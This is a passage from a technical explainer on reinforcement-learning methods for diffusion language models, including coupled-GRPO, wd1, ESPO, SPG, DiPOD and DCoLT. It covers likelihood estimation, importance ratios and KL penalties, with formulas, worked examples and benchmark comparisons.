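| Independent: hide "return" and "+", then "return" and "a" | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Independent: hide "a" and "b" both times | 0 | −2.0 | 0 | −2.8 | −4.8 |

Any coupled pair gives −3.2. Two independent masks also give −3.2 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.73. With independent masks, each token has a one-in-four chance of staying visible both times and getting no training signal, and a one-in-four chance of being masked both times and counting double.

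The general rule concerns the average of two estimates, each with variance $\sigma^2$ and with correlation $r$ between them:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}(1+r).$$

Independent masks have $r=0$. In the example, each coupled mask includes whatever the other leaves out, so $r=-1$ and the variance vanishes. Coupling masks this way is a form of antithetic sampling, and Gong and colleagues prove that it reduces the variance.

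Coupling can't remove all of the variation in a real model, because a token's score depends on which other tokens are visible. If "b" scores −1.4 when "return" and "+" are visible but −0.8 when "a" and "+" are, the total still depends on which coupled pair the sampler draws. Uneven splits also depart from the ELBO's weighting. When one mask hides a single token and the other hides three, each token still gets one score, but the ELBO would weight the lone token three times as heavily as each of the others.

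Apple's *DiffuCoder* (2025), the code release, uses one such pair per answer. It also scores the answer once fully masked and averages that score with the pair's, which takes three passes per model. Half of each token's $\phi$ therefore still comes from the biased one-step estimate.

DiffuCoder is a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model for code, adapted from the autoregressive Qwen2.5-Coder. For reinforcement learning, Gong and colleagues selected 21,000 hard programming problems with test cases and sampled the model's answers at a temperature of 1.2 instead of the default 0.2. A higher temperature makes less probable choices more common. In a diffusion model it also varies the order in which the sampler fills positions, and Gong and colleagues found that this raised the chance of at least one correct program in ten attempts. GRPO needs varied answers because when every answer in a group earns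 the same reward, their advantages are all zero.

| Benchmark | DiffuCoder-Instruct | With coupled-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 65.2 | 68.3 |
| MBPP | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| MBPP+ | 61.9 | 67.5 |
| BigCodeBench, full | 35.7 | 40.4 |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 12.2 | 10.8 |

The change on HumanEval is two problems out of 164. The gain is larger on the benchmark versions marked with a plus, which add stricter tests. The average of the two plus versions, called EvalPlus, rises by about 4.4 points to 67.9. This is a good gain for one epoch of training, the length given on the page for Apple's *DiffuCoder-7B-cpGRPO*. Qwen2.5-Coder, fine-tuned on the same instruction data without reinforcement learning, still scores higher on EvalPlus, at 70.9.

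The trained model also loses less accuracy than DiffuCoder-Instruct when the sampler takes half as many steps. Gong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model depends less on left-to-right order. If they are right, coupled-GRPO improves the parallel generation that makes diffusion models fast.

### wd1: no ratio at all

More masks make $\phi$ less noisy, but the exponential in GRPO's ratio still magnifies any remaining error. Tang and colleagues examined ratios on GSM8K just after an update and found that ELBO-based ratios varied widely from draw to draw, and that d1's ratios could be far from them. Their method, wd1, avoids the ratio by deriving a different loss.

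The derivation begins much like DPO's. The trained model should earn a high advantage while staying close to both the model that sampled the answers, with penalty $\lambda$, and the reference model, with penalty $\beta$. The best such model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)^{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\beta}}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{\lambda+\beta}}\;\exp\left(\frac{A(x,y)}{\lambda+\beta}\right).$$

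DPO solves an equation of this kind for the reward. Tang and colleagues instead fit the trained model to $\pi^*$ by minimizing the KL divergence from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_\theta$. This amounts to likelihood training on sampled answers, where each answer's weight grows exponentially with its advantage. In their experiments they set $\beta=0$, which removes the reference model, so all the answers come from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$.

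These weights are always positive, so training would make even the wrong answers more probable. If all the answers in a group were wrong, it would reinforce them equally. wd1 therefore subtracts a second set of weights that favours the bad answers:

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(w_i^+-w_i^-\big)\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\right],\qquad w_i^{\pm}=\frac{e^{\pm\psi A_i}}{\sum_j e^{\pm\psi A_j}}.$$

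Here $\psi=1/(\lambda+\beta)$, and the advantage $A_i$ is the reward minus the group's mean, without division by the standard deviation. Suppose $\psi=1$ and one of four answers is correct, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The correct answer then has a net weight of 0.37 and each wrong answer has −0.12. Their advantages are 0.75 and −0.25, also in a ratio of 3 to −1.

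The proportions match in this way whenever rewards take only two values, because both sets of weights add up to one. Within a single prompt, the exponentials then change only the overall scale. In practice the match is approximate, because wd1 normalizes the weights over all the prompts in a batch. Tang and colleagues credit the exponential weights for most of the fast convergence they see in an extension of the method, but that seems doubtful for right-or-wrong rewards. wd1 clearly differs from GRPO in having no ratio and no clipping.

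Without the exponential, $\log\pi_\theta$ enters the loss linearly, so an unbiased estimate of the ELBO would give an unbiased estimate of the ELBO-based loss. However, wd1 uses the same one-step estimate as d1, including the partly masked prompt. That estimate is biased, and averaging doesn't remove the bias even when the loss is linear.

Tang and colleagues trained LLaDA 8B Instruct on each task's training data with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights. The table gives accuracy in percent for answers of up to 256 and 512 tokens.

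| Task and answer length | Untrained LLaDA | diffu-GRPO | d1 | wd1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 256 | 6.7 | 16.1 | 17.6 | 76.4 |
| Sudoku, 512 | 5.5 | 11.7 | 16.2 | 62.8 |
| Countdown, 256 | 19.5 | 27.0 | 25.8 | 51.2 |
| Countdown, 512 | 16.0 | 34.0 | 35.2 | 46.1 |
| GSM8K, 256 | 76.7 | 80.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| GSM8K, 512 | 78.2 | 79.1 | 82.0 | 82.3 |
| MATH500, 256 | 32.4 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
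| MATH500, 512 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 39.0 |

In an earlier version of the paper, wd1 reached 25.2% and 24.2% on Sudoku after 5,000 steps. Tang and colleagues then extended the run to 12,500 steps, so wd1's 59-point lead over d1 may come as much from the extra training as from the loss. wd1 also has a substantial advantage on Countdown, but it scores the same as plain diffu-GRPO on MATH500.

wd1 reduces training time and computation modestly compared with d1. A training step takes 81 seconds on four A100s, compared with 104 for d1, and uses about 10% less computation. wd1 also skips d1's two hours of supervised fine-tuning, which helped wd1 little when Tang and colleagues added it back.

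The ablation shows that performance depends heavily on the negative weights. With only $w^+$, the form that the derivation yields, Countdown accuracy falls to 13.7% and 4.7%, below the untrained model, and GSM8K accuracy at 256 tokens falls from 76.7% to 65.7%. Training on $w^-$ alone also fails. A possible explanation, given the proportions above, is that the weights approximate GRPO's centred advantages only when both sets are used.

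The extension, wd1++, rewards the complete drafts that a diffusion model predicts on the way to its answer, along with the final answer. With all weights updated, it reached 84.5% on GSM8K and 44.2% on MATH500 after only 20 training steps. Ordinary wd1, also with all weights updated, scores 82.7% and 43.6%, so the drafts add little on MATH500.

### A token's share of the ELBO is not a probability

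UniGRPO and coupled-GRPO both rest on splitting the ELBO into one term per token. Ou and colleagues object that the ELBO bounds the log-likelihood of a whole answer and that its parts have no such meaning. Token $k$'s share is

$$\mathcal B_\theta^k(y\mid x)=\mathbb E_{t,\,y_t}\left[\frac1t\,\mathbf 1[y_t^k=\mathrm M]\,\log p_\theta(y^k\mid y_t,x)\right],$$

and the shares add up to the ELBO. But $\exp(\mathcal B_\theta^k)$ is not the probability of token $k$ given anything in particular.

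In the earlier two-token example, the model gives A a probability of 0.5 when both positions are masked and 0.8 when B is visible. A's share of the ELBO is the average of the two logarithms, so its exponential is the geometric mean, $\sqrt{0.5\times0.8}=0.63$. If C is the only other token the model considers for that position, its probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2, and their geometric mean is 0.32. The two means add up to 0.95, whereas probabilities would have to add up to 1.

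An importance ratio corrects for the fact that an older model wrote the answers, and the correction is valid only for real probabilities. How much this matters depends on how far the model has moved. At the first update after sampling, every ratio equals 1 if the models share masks. All the tokens in an answer have the same advantage, so their gradients add up to

$$A_i\sum_k\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal B_\theta^k(y_i\mid x)=A_i\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal B_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

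which is the gradient for the whole answer. Up to that point, the split is harmless.

Problems start in later updates on the same batch. Suppose A's share of the ELBO has risen by 0.3 and B's has fallen by 0.3. The ELBO hasn't changed, so by this measure the answer AB is as probable as when the model wrote it. But the token ratios are now 1.35 for A and 0.74 for B. With a positive advantage and a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, GRPO stops reinforcing A and keeps reinforcing B. This would be reasonable in an autoregressive model, where both tokens' probabilities would really have changed. Here, the only change may be in how the ELBO is divided between the tokens.

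In Sudoku experiments by Ou and colleagues, a run that used each token's share of the ELBO learned at first, then became unstable and collapsed. Runs that used the one-step estimate barely learned.

Still, these substitutes need only one to three passes per model for each update, and they did raise scores. In Ou and colleagues' own benchmark runs, training Dream 7B with diffu-GRPO raised average accuracy over three answer lengths from 8.5% to 61.7% on Sudoku and from 11.2% to 30.8% on Countdown. A crude likelihood estimate can evidently be enough when the reward is clear and the answers are short. The gain depends heavily on the base model, though, since the same method raised LLaDA's Sudoku accuracy only from 15.7% to 22.2%.

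Their runs also complicate the case for removing the ratio. On Dream, wd1 did better than diffu-GRPO on Countdown, scoring 36.3%, but much worse on Sudoku, scoring 33.0%. On LLaDA, it scored 23.1% on Sudoku, close to the result in the earlier version of the wd1 paper but far below the 76.4% in the later version. LLaDA's score before reinforcement learning also differs between the papers. With answers of up to 256 tokens, it solves 6.7% of the puzzles in one and 16.2% in the other.

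Saving compute is the weaker of the reply's two arguments. Sampling an answer already takes dozens to hundreds of passes, so an extra pass or two to score it adds relatively little, even though passes that compute gradients take more compute. Coupled-GRPO uses extra scoring passes, but it still clips each token separately.

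## GRPO on whole sequences

The ELBO bounds the probability of a complete answer, so one can use it to compute a single importance ratio for each answer instead of splitting it among tokens. This matches GRPO's rewards, which already give every token in an answer the same advantage. Ou and colleagues built ELBO-based sequence-level policy optimization (ESPO) on this idea and applied it to LLaDA and Dream.

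### One ratio per answer

In its simplest form, the ratio for answer $y_i$ is

$$\rho_i=\exp\big(\mathcal B_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\mathcal B_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)\big).$$

A single sequence ratio, the exponential of the difference between the two ELBOs, replaces all the token ratios, while the group advantage and the clipping stay the same. Ou and colleagues found this form unusable because the difference grows with the length of the answer and the exponential magnifies it. If the ELBO of a 250-token answer rises by 0.04 per token, the difference is 10 and the ratio is about 22,000. An equal fall gives a ratio of about 0.00005.

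ESPO therefore divides the difference by the length $L_i$ of the answer, an idea from GSPO, a sequence-level method for autoregressive models:

$$\rho_i=\exp\left(\frac{1}{L_i}\big[\mathcal B_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\mathcal B_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)\big]\right).$$

In the example, the ratio is now 1.04 or 0.96.

The division also removes a problem with token ratios, where the ELBO weight $L/l$ magnifies each hidden token's change before the exponential. With one ratio per answer, the length $L$ cancels, leaving the average change over the $l$ hidden tokens.

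However, the result is no longer a true importance ratio. If a 250-token answer has become twice as probable since sampling, the correct ratio is 2, but ESPO uses the 250th root of 2, which is about 1.003. ESPO therefore barely corrects for changes in the model since sampling. Clipping also becomes much looser. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, the estimated probability of such an answer could grow by a factor of more than $10^{19}$ before clipping had any effect. This may be why the KL penalty matters so much in ESPO.

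Token ratios and the sequence ratio still give the same gradient at the first update on a batch. ESPO makes eight updates on each batch, so the choice of ratio affects the other seven.

### Three estimates of the KL penalty

GRPO's usual KL estimate contains an exponential too. Write $d=\mathcal B_\theta(y\mid x)-\mathcal B_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the difference from the reference model. Ou and colleagues compared three estimates on Sudoku:

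| Estimate | Formula | Value at d = 10 | Value at d = −10 | Training result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $d$ | 10 | −10 | rose, then collapsed to zero reward |
| k2 | $d^2/2$ | 50 | 50 | learned steadily |
| k3, used in GRPO | $e^{-d}-1+d$ | 9 | 22,015 | stalled at a low reward |

The k3 estimate causes little trouble for single tokens, whose log-probabilities seldom change by much. For whole answers, $d$ can easily reach −10, and Ou and colleagues saw rare but extreme spikes in both the penalty and the gradient. The k3 gradient also differs slightly from the intended one, because on average it reduces the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained model, while GRPO's objective uses the divergence in the other direction.

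The k1 estimate has the correct average value, but its gradient is zero on average. Each sampled answer adds a gradient term that lowers its own log-probability, and these terms cancel because probabilities must add up to one. The penalty therefore doesn't keep the model close to the reference model.

With an ELBO, k1 may even do harm, because the probabilities implied by the ELBOs of all answers don't have to sum to one. The model can lower all the ELBOs at once by making its predictions less consistent across unmasking orders, which widens the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. This would explain why the KL estimate fell far below zero in the k1 run, although a real KL divergence can't be negative.

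The k2 estimate has no exponential, and with exact likelihoods its average gradient equals that of the intended KL divergence. Noise in the ELBOs adds to the squared difference, so ESPO uses the same masks for both models, as VRPO does.

Better regularization alone doesn't explain ESPO's results. When Ou and colleagues gave diffu-GRPO the k2 estimate, its average Sudoku accuracy on LLaDA was 22.7%, compared with 22.2% for k3. Regularization still matters, because the whole-answer ratio failed with k1 and k3.

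### The Sudoku ablation

Ou and colleagues also trained LLaDA on Sudoku with every combination of ratio and likelihood estimate:

| | One-step estimate | ELBO |
|---|---|---|
| One ratio per token | barely learned | learned at first, then collapsed |
| One ratio per answer | barely learned | learned quickly and stayed stable |

The one-step estimate failed with both kinds of ratio, so treating the answer as a single action was not enough. The ELBO alone was not enough either.

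This is good evidence for the combination on one task and one base model, but it doesn't show that the other combinations always fail. Diffu-GRPO, which uses token ratios with the one-step estimate, still learned Sudoku fairly well on Dream. In *SPG*'s experiments, a reimplementation of UniGRPO with LLaDA solved 59% to 67% of Sudoku puzzles, given three worked examples in the prompt. The original UniGRPO leaves out the factor $1/t$, so its token ratios avoid the magnification described above. That factor may therefore have contributed as much to the collapse in the ablation as splitting the ELBO did.

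### Results on LLaDA and Dream

In the main experiments, Ou and colleagues trained a separate model for each maths and planning task, limiting answers to 256 tokens during training. They used two random masks per ELBO estimate and paired each with its complement, as in coupled-GRPO. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over answer lengths of 128, 256 and 512 tokens.

| Base model and task | Untrained | diffu-GRPO | wd1 | ESPO |
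|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 75.9 | 78.0 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| LLaDA, MATH | 37.0 | 37.7 | 36.9 | 39.5 |
| LLaDA, Countdown | 18.7 | 33.9 | 48.3 | 81.0 |
| LLaDA, Sudoku | 15.7 | 22.2 | 23.1 | 86.0 |
| Dream, GSM8K | 79.3 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 81.3 |
| Dream, MATH | 44.0 | 45.1 | 45.8 | 46.0 |
| Dream, Countdown | 11.2 | 30.8 | 36.3 | 66.8 |
| Dream, Sudoku | 8.5 | 61.7 | 33.0 | 71.8 |

ESPO has the highest average in every row. It improves on the untrained models by 55 to 71 points on the planning tasks and by 2 to 6 points in maths. Its lead depends on the base model. On Sudoku, it beats the next-best method by 63 points with LLaDA but by only 10 with Dream. The order of diffu-GRPO and wd1 on Sudoku also differs between the two base models, so a ranking from one base model is a poor guide to the ranking on another.

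Ou and colleagues plausibly attribute the planning gains to the whole-answer objective, since a Sudoku grid or an arithmetic expression is right only if all its parts fit together. But some of the Sudoku gain probably comes from learning to use the answer format. With a 24-token limit and the prompt format from its original release, Dream solved 98.1% of the puzzles before ESPO training and 98.0% after. It could therefore already solve such puzzles, and failed mostly when it was prompted to reason first and given room for hundreds of tokens. A sample answer from LLaDA after ESPO training also suggests this, because its reasoning mentions trying different combinations but shows none of them before giving a correct grid.

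Memorization may also affect the Sudoku results. There are only 288 completed four-by-four Sudoku grids, so a random split of the puzzles will usually put the same solutions in the training and test sets. *SPG* avoids this by training on puzzles drawn from 200 of the grids and testing on puzzles drawn from the other 88. Ou and colleagues follow the earlier d1 setup, so their scores may include memorized grids. Memorization is a less likely explanation for the gains on Countdown.

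Training length also affects the results. In Tang and colleagues' longer run, wd1 reached 76.4% on Sudoku, not far below ESPO's 84.7% at the same answer length, so most of ESPO's lead over wd1 on that task could come from the training settings.

Two explanations for the small gains in maths remain untested. Ou and colleagues suggest that the base models' knowledge limits the gains. Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) suspect in *DiPOD* that the fixed answer length leaves too little room for long reasoning. Doubling the length at test time from 256 to 512 tokens reduces ESPO's gain on MATH with LLaDA from 3.8 points to 2.0, but a fair test would also require training on longer answers.

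On coding benchmarks, ESPO raised LLaDA's average score from 37.8% to 40.1% on HumanEval and from 37.8% to 45.4% on MBPP, while diffu-GRPO and wd1 slightly lowered both. LLaDA 1.5, trained with VRPO, scores 40.3% on HumanEval and 39.4% on MBPP. Training on unit-test rewards can thus match or beat training on a much larger set of general preferences on these benchmarks. Ou and colleagues updated all the weights in the code experiments, which made wd1 collapse until they retuned its default settings.

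Extra masks raise the cost of ESPO only moderately. For a network with $N$ parameters and an answer of $L$ tokens, Ou and colleagues estimate the total number of arithmetic operations per answer as

$$2NL\,(K+6\mu n),$$

where $K$ is the number of denoising steps, $\mu$ the number of updates per batch and $n$ the number of complementary mask pairs per estimate. With 256 steps and eight updates, going from one pair to four raises the total by 47%. The measured time for 100 training steps rose by 61%, from 5.6 to 9.1 hours. In DPO, which writes no answers during training, the same change would roughly quadruple the cost. The extra pairs clearly sped up learning on Sudoku but made little difference on Countdown.

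### Lowering the probability of wrong answers

ESPO uses the ELBO for good and bad answers alike, although lowering a lower bound need not make a bad answer much less likely.

In the earlier two-token example, the model gives A a probability of 0.5 when both positions are masked and 0.8 when B is visible. It gives B a probability of 0.4 when both are masked and 0.7 when A is visible. Suppose AB is a wrong answer, and training cuts A's probability when both positions are masked from 0.5 to 0.001. The model will almost never write A first, but it can still write B first and then A. It now produces AB 16% of the time, down from 33.5%, but the ELBO corresponds to a probability of only 1.5%. Cutting the same probability further would lower the ELBO without limit, but the model would still produce AB 16% of the time.

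Sandwiched policy gradient (SPG) uses a different quantity for answers with a negative advantage. It derives from an upper bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal U_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac1\gamma\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log\,\mathbb E_{t,\,y_t}\left[\frac1t\,\mathbf 1[y_t^k=\mathrm M]\,p_\theta(y^k\mid y_t,x)^{\gamma}\right],\qquad \gamma\ge1.$$

The ELBO averages the logarithms of a token's probabilities, whereas $\mathcal U$ averages the probabilities, raised to the power $\gamma$, and then takes the logarithm. With $\gamma=1$, the example looks like this:

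| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO | −1.095 | −4.202 |
| Exact log-likelihood | −1.094 | −1.830 |
| SPG's $\mathcal U$ | −1.029 | −1.513 |

The two quantities also affect training differently. The ELBO gives equal weight to the log-probability of A in both contexts, even after one probability has fallen close to zero. $\mathcal U$ weights each context by its probability, so after the change 99.9% of the weight falls on the context where B is visible, which is the only way the model still writes AB.

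The theorem behind SPG's upper bound doesn't guarantee that $\mathcal U$ alone lies above the log-likelihood. The theorem adds a constant to $\mathcal U$, which SPG drops because it doesn't affect the gradient, but this constant grows without limit as the number of diffusion steps increases. In the two-token case with $\gamma=1$, $\mathcal U$ does lie above the log-likelihood if seeing the other token makes both A and B more probable, as it usually should. It may not if seeing the other token makes one more probable and the other less.

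The logarithm outside the average also makes the estimate biased when the number of masks is small. With a single mask there is nothing to average, so the extra weight on larger probabilities disappears. SPG's best version therefore uses an equal mixture of $\mathcal U$ and the ELBO for bad answers. Its loss multiplies each answer's advantage by the appropriate bound, with no importance ratio, clipping or KL penalty.

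The ablation in *SPG* changes only how the method treats answers with negative advantages. The figures are accuracies averaged over three answer lengths, and the Sudoku prompts include three worked examples.

| Treatment of bad answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| $\mathcal U$ | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
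| Mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from using bad answers at all, even with the flawed ELBO. Replacing the ELBO with the mixture adds another 1 to 8 points.

The choice of masks can matter more than the choice of bound. LLaDA generates text in blocks from left to right, so later blocks are never filled in while an earlier one is blank. SPG's masks follow this pattern by leaving the blocks before a randomly chosen one mostly visible, masking random tokens within the chosen block, and hiding all later blocks. Compared with fully random masks, these masks raised Countdown accuracy from 62.8% to 69.9% for the mixture and from 45.4% to 69.3% for $\mathcal U$ alone.

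Another way to avoid making any answer less probable is to add a constant to all the advantages so that none is negative. With exact likelihoods, this doesn't change the average gradient. With the ELBO, it performed poorly, averaging at most 31.6% on Countdown. Training then makes every sampled answer more probable, including the wrong ones, and the model loses the extra exploration that comes from making bad answers less probable.

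### Keeping the bound tight

Jiang and colleagues address the widening gap directly. If $D_\theta$ is the gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO, then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal B_\theta=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta-\nabla_\theta D_\theta.$$

When the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood is zero, its gradient is also zero, so the ELBO gives the correct update direction. As training opens the gap, part of each update changes the gap instead of the likelihood. In a two-token model small enough for exact calculation, the gap grew substantially under an ELBO-only method and less, though still noticeably, under SPG.

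Their remedy, DiPOD, adds a small bonus for raising the ELBO of every sampled answer, good or bad:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[g_i+0.05\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal B_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\big].$$

Here $g_i$ is the usual update for answer $i$, $m$ is the number of answers and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A model can't make its own answers more probable on average, because it already matches its own distribution. The bonus therefore tightens the bound while leaving the average behaviour roughly unchanged.

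When $g_i$ is $A_i\nabla_\theta\mathcal B_\theta$, the bonus is equivalent to adding 0.05 to every advantage. The failed reward shift also raised every advantage, but this bonus is small enough that most bad answers still have a negative advantage. The bonus has the opposite effect to the k1 penalty, which lowers the ELBO of every sampled answer and so tends to open the gap.

Jiang and colleagues trained LLaDA with and without the bonus and tested it at 256 tokens, without worked examples in the prompt:

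| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO for all answers | 81.5 | 36.6 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| ELBO for all answers, with bonus | 83.2 | 37.0 | 75.4 | 25.8 |
| SPG | 84.2 | 37.8 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
| SPG with bonus | 84.9 | 40.0 | 80.1 | 97.6 |

The bonus helps in every case, and by a large margin on Countdown. The exact size of the gains is uncertain, because Jiang and colleagues say results can differ substantially between random seeds, and they used the seeds from SPG's code. SPG scored 70.7% on Countdown at the same length in its own paper, almost 19 points higher than in the rerun.

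ESPO also relies on the ELBO alone, yet it learned both planning tasks. Its k2 penalty may partly substitute for the bonus, because it pushes an answer's ELBO back up once training has lowered it below the reference model's. None of these comparisons tested ESPO with the bonus, or ELBO-only training with and without k2 on the same seeds.

### Less noise, less memory

Several other methods aim mainly to estimate the ELBO with less compute or less variance. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* finds that most of the variance comes from the random masking level. It also finds that the loss rises smoothly and steadily with the masking level. The ELBO is minus the area under this curve, so group diffusion policy optimization (GDPO) estimates it with Gaussian quadrature, a standard technique that evaluates the loss at two or three fixed levels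 and combines the results with set weights. The usual two-point version uses levels of about 21% and 79%. Only the choice of which tokens to mask remains random. On 1,000 web texts, this gave lower error and lower variance than the same number of random draws, and two or three levels were enough for most of the benefit.

GDPO also gives each answer one ratio, but its published objective divides by length outside the exponential, so the ratio can still become extremely large, as in the form that Ou and colleagues rejected. GRPO's objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, which limits the effect of a very large ratio when an answer's advantage is positive. When the advantage is negative, both terms are negative and the smaller is the unclipped one, so the large ratio remains. StableDRL, a 2026 method, clips every ratio regardless of the advantage.

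Memory also limits the number of masks. The gradient of an exponential depends on the whole estimate inside it, so a simple implementation must keep the intermediate results of every masked copy until it has processed them all, and memory use grows with each mask. According to the survey by Ma and colleagues, BGPO replaces the objective with a lower bound that keeps memory use constant, allowing many more masks. A bound that is a plain sum over masks has this property, because a program can add each copy's gradient to the total and discard its intermediate results before processing the next.

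*Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation during generation with spatio-temporal pruning (STP). STP copies 5% of the tokens from answers the model wrote earlier and fills in the last 5% of the masks in one step. It never copies tokens from the final answer, since the model could then earn a reward for text it hadn't written. The copied tokens stay visible in the ELBO, which reduces variance by leaving fewer random choices. Training took 13.1% less time than with diffu-GRPO. STP addresses noise but keeps GRPO's token ratios, so it doesn't settle how to define the ratio. It could be combined with a sequence-level objective.

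LLaDA2.1, a larger model, also uses an ELBO in its reinforcement learning. Its predecessor, LLaDA2.0, uses a blockwise estimator that keeps earlier text visible, as SPG's masks do.

Two other methods from 2026 handle poor likelihood estimates differently. RSPO calibrates the ratios against targets implied by the rewards. GDSD does not use the ELBO and instead trains the model to match its own predictions after adjusting them for the advantages. The table gives the best score that Ma and colleagues list for each method across all test settings. Small differences mean little because these scores can come from different settings. SPG's Sudoku score, for example, comes from prompts with worked examples.

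| Method | GSM8K | MATH or MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 82.3 | 38.2 | 67.2 | 25.1 |
| STP | 81.0 | 36.6 | 66.0 | – |
| BGPO | 84.3 | 45.7 | 87.5 | 26.9 |
| SPG | 86.1 | 41.8 | 71.5 | 94.0 |
| ESPO | 83.7 | 43.4 | 82.0 | 92.7 |
| RSPO | 82.6 | 42.1 | 78.8 | 92.1 |
| GDSD | 86.4 | 44.6 | 85.6 | 92.0 |
| StableDRL | 92.4 | 79.2 | 84.8 | 92.4 |

BGPO has the best Countdown score and one of the worst on Sudoku, so a better likelihood estimate doesn't help equally on every task. StableDRL's lead in maths probably comes from its base model. It trained both SDAR and LLaDA, and two other methods that used SDAR reach 85% and 87% on MATH500, while every method that the survey lists with LLaDA alone stays below 50%.

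## Reinforcement learning on the denoising steps

The ELBO and the one-step estimate use only the finished answer, which they mask again to score. Several methods instead record the series of partly masked texts that the sampler produced before reaching that answer. They treat each unmasking step as an action, reward only the final answer, and train on the probability of the recorded path. That probability is exact, but computing it takes one forward pass per step.

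### The probability of a path

Let $z_0$ be the fully masked answer and $z_T=y$ the finished one. At step $t$ the sampler chooses a set $U_t$ of masked positions and writes a token at each. The path $\tau$ has the probability

$$\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}s_\theta(U_t\mid z_{t-1},x)\prod_{i\in U_t}p_\theta(y^i\mid z_{t-1},x),$$

where $s_\theta$ is the probability of choosing those positions. Multiplying the token probabilities within a step involves no approximation, because the sampler really does draw those tokens independently.

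Reinforcement learning can work with this quantity because an answer's probability is the sum of its paths' probabilities. Averaging the reward over answers therefore gives the same result as averaging it over paths, and the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[r]=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)\big].$$

The log-probability of a denoising path is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps. Working with paths therefore avoids the logarithm of a sum over paths, which other methods had to replace with a bound.

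Take the two-token answer AB again. Its tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 when the model fills in A first, and 0.4 and 0.8 when it fills in B first. Suppose the sampler fills A's position first 60% of the time.

| Quantity | Calculation | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Path with A first | log(0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7) | −1.561 |
| Path with B first | log(0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8) | −2.056 |
| Answer AB under this sampler | log(0.210 + 0.128) | −1.085 |
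| ELBO | mean of log 0.35 and log 0.32 | −1.095 |

Either path would be a far worse estimate of the answer's log-probability than the ELBO, but the gradient doesn't need such an estimate. If the model wrote AB with A first and earned a reward, the update raises the three probabilities on that path (0.6, 0.5 and 0.7). Training on the ELBO would raise all four token probabilities, including the two that this path never used, but not the 0.6, because the ELBO has no term for it.

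The missing term matters most when the orders give an answer very different probabilities. In the earlier example, the rejected answer AB had probability 0.60 under one order and 0.07 under the other. If the sampler goes from choosing each order half the time to choosing the second nine times in ten, AB's probability falls from 0.335 to 0.123, while the ELBO stays the same. Wrong answers also cause fewer problems than with the ELBO, because lowering the probability of a sampled path is part of an unbiased gradient.

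### Training the choice of positions

LLaDA's usual rule keeps the most confident predictions, so the choice of positions has no probability that training could adjust. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing the Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought with Diffusion Language Models*, replaced the rule with a learned one. Their method, DCoLT, adds a module of one transformer block that gives every masked position a score $h$. The sampler then draws $K$ positions one after another, without replacement:

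$$s_\theta(U_t\mid z_{t-1},x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{h_{u_k}}}{\sum_{j\in M_k}e^{h_j}}.$$

Here $u_k$ is the $k$-th position drawn and $M_k$ is the set of positions still available at that draw. If three positions have $e^h$ values of 6, 3 and 1, the sampler draws the first and then the second with probability 6/10 × 3/4, or 0.45.

DCoLT trains the module and the network together with GRPO, using a separate ratio for each step. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or a program that passes all its unit tests, and 0 otherwise. Because the loss is a sum over steps, the training code can compute the gradient for one step, add it to the total and free the memory before the next.

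In an ablation with 64 decoding steps, a quarter of the usual number, LLaDA 8B scored 47.3% on GSM8K before training. Training only the new module raised this to 69.2%, and training everything raised it to 81.1%. Much of the 22-point gain from the order alone may be recovered accuracy that was lost to fast decoding, since LLaDA scores 78.3% with all 256 steps. The ablation also has no run that trains the network without the module.

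*Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* comes closer to making that comparison. It needs no extra module, because it turns the model's own confidence into a distribution over positions. Across four maths and code benchmarks and three answer lengths, its full method does 2.2 to 4.3 points better than a path-based method that scores only tokens. Some of that gain may come from the sampler, which now picks positions at random and so tries more varied paths.

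DCoLT also works on SEDD, an older diffusion model with about 400 million parameters. SEDD trained with DCoLT reached 96.2% on small Sudoku puzzles, compared with 74.6% for a GPT-2 of similar size also trained with reinforcement learning.

### Fewer passes per path

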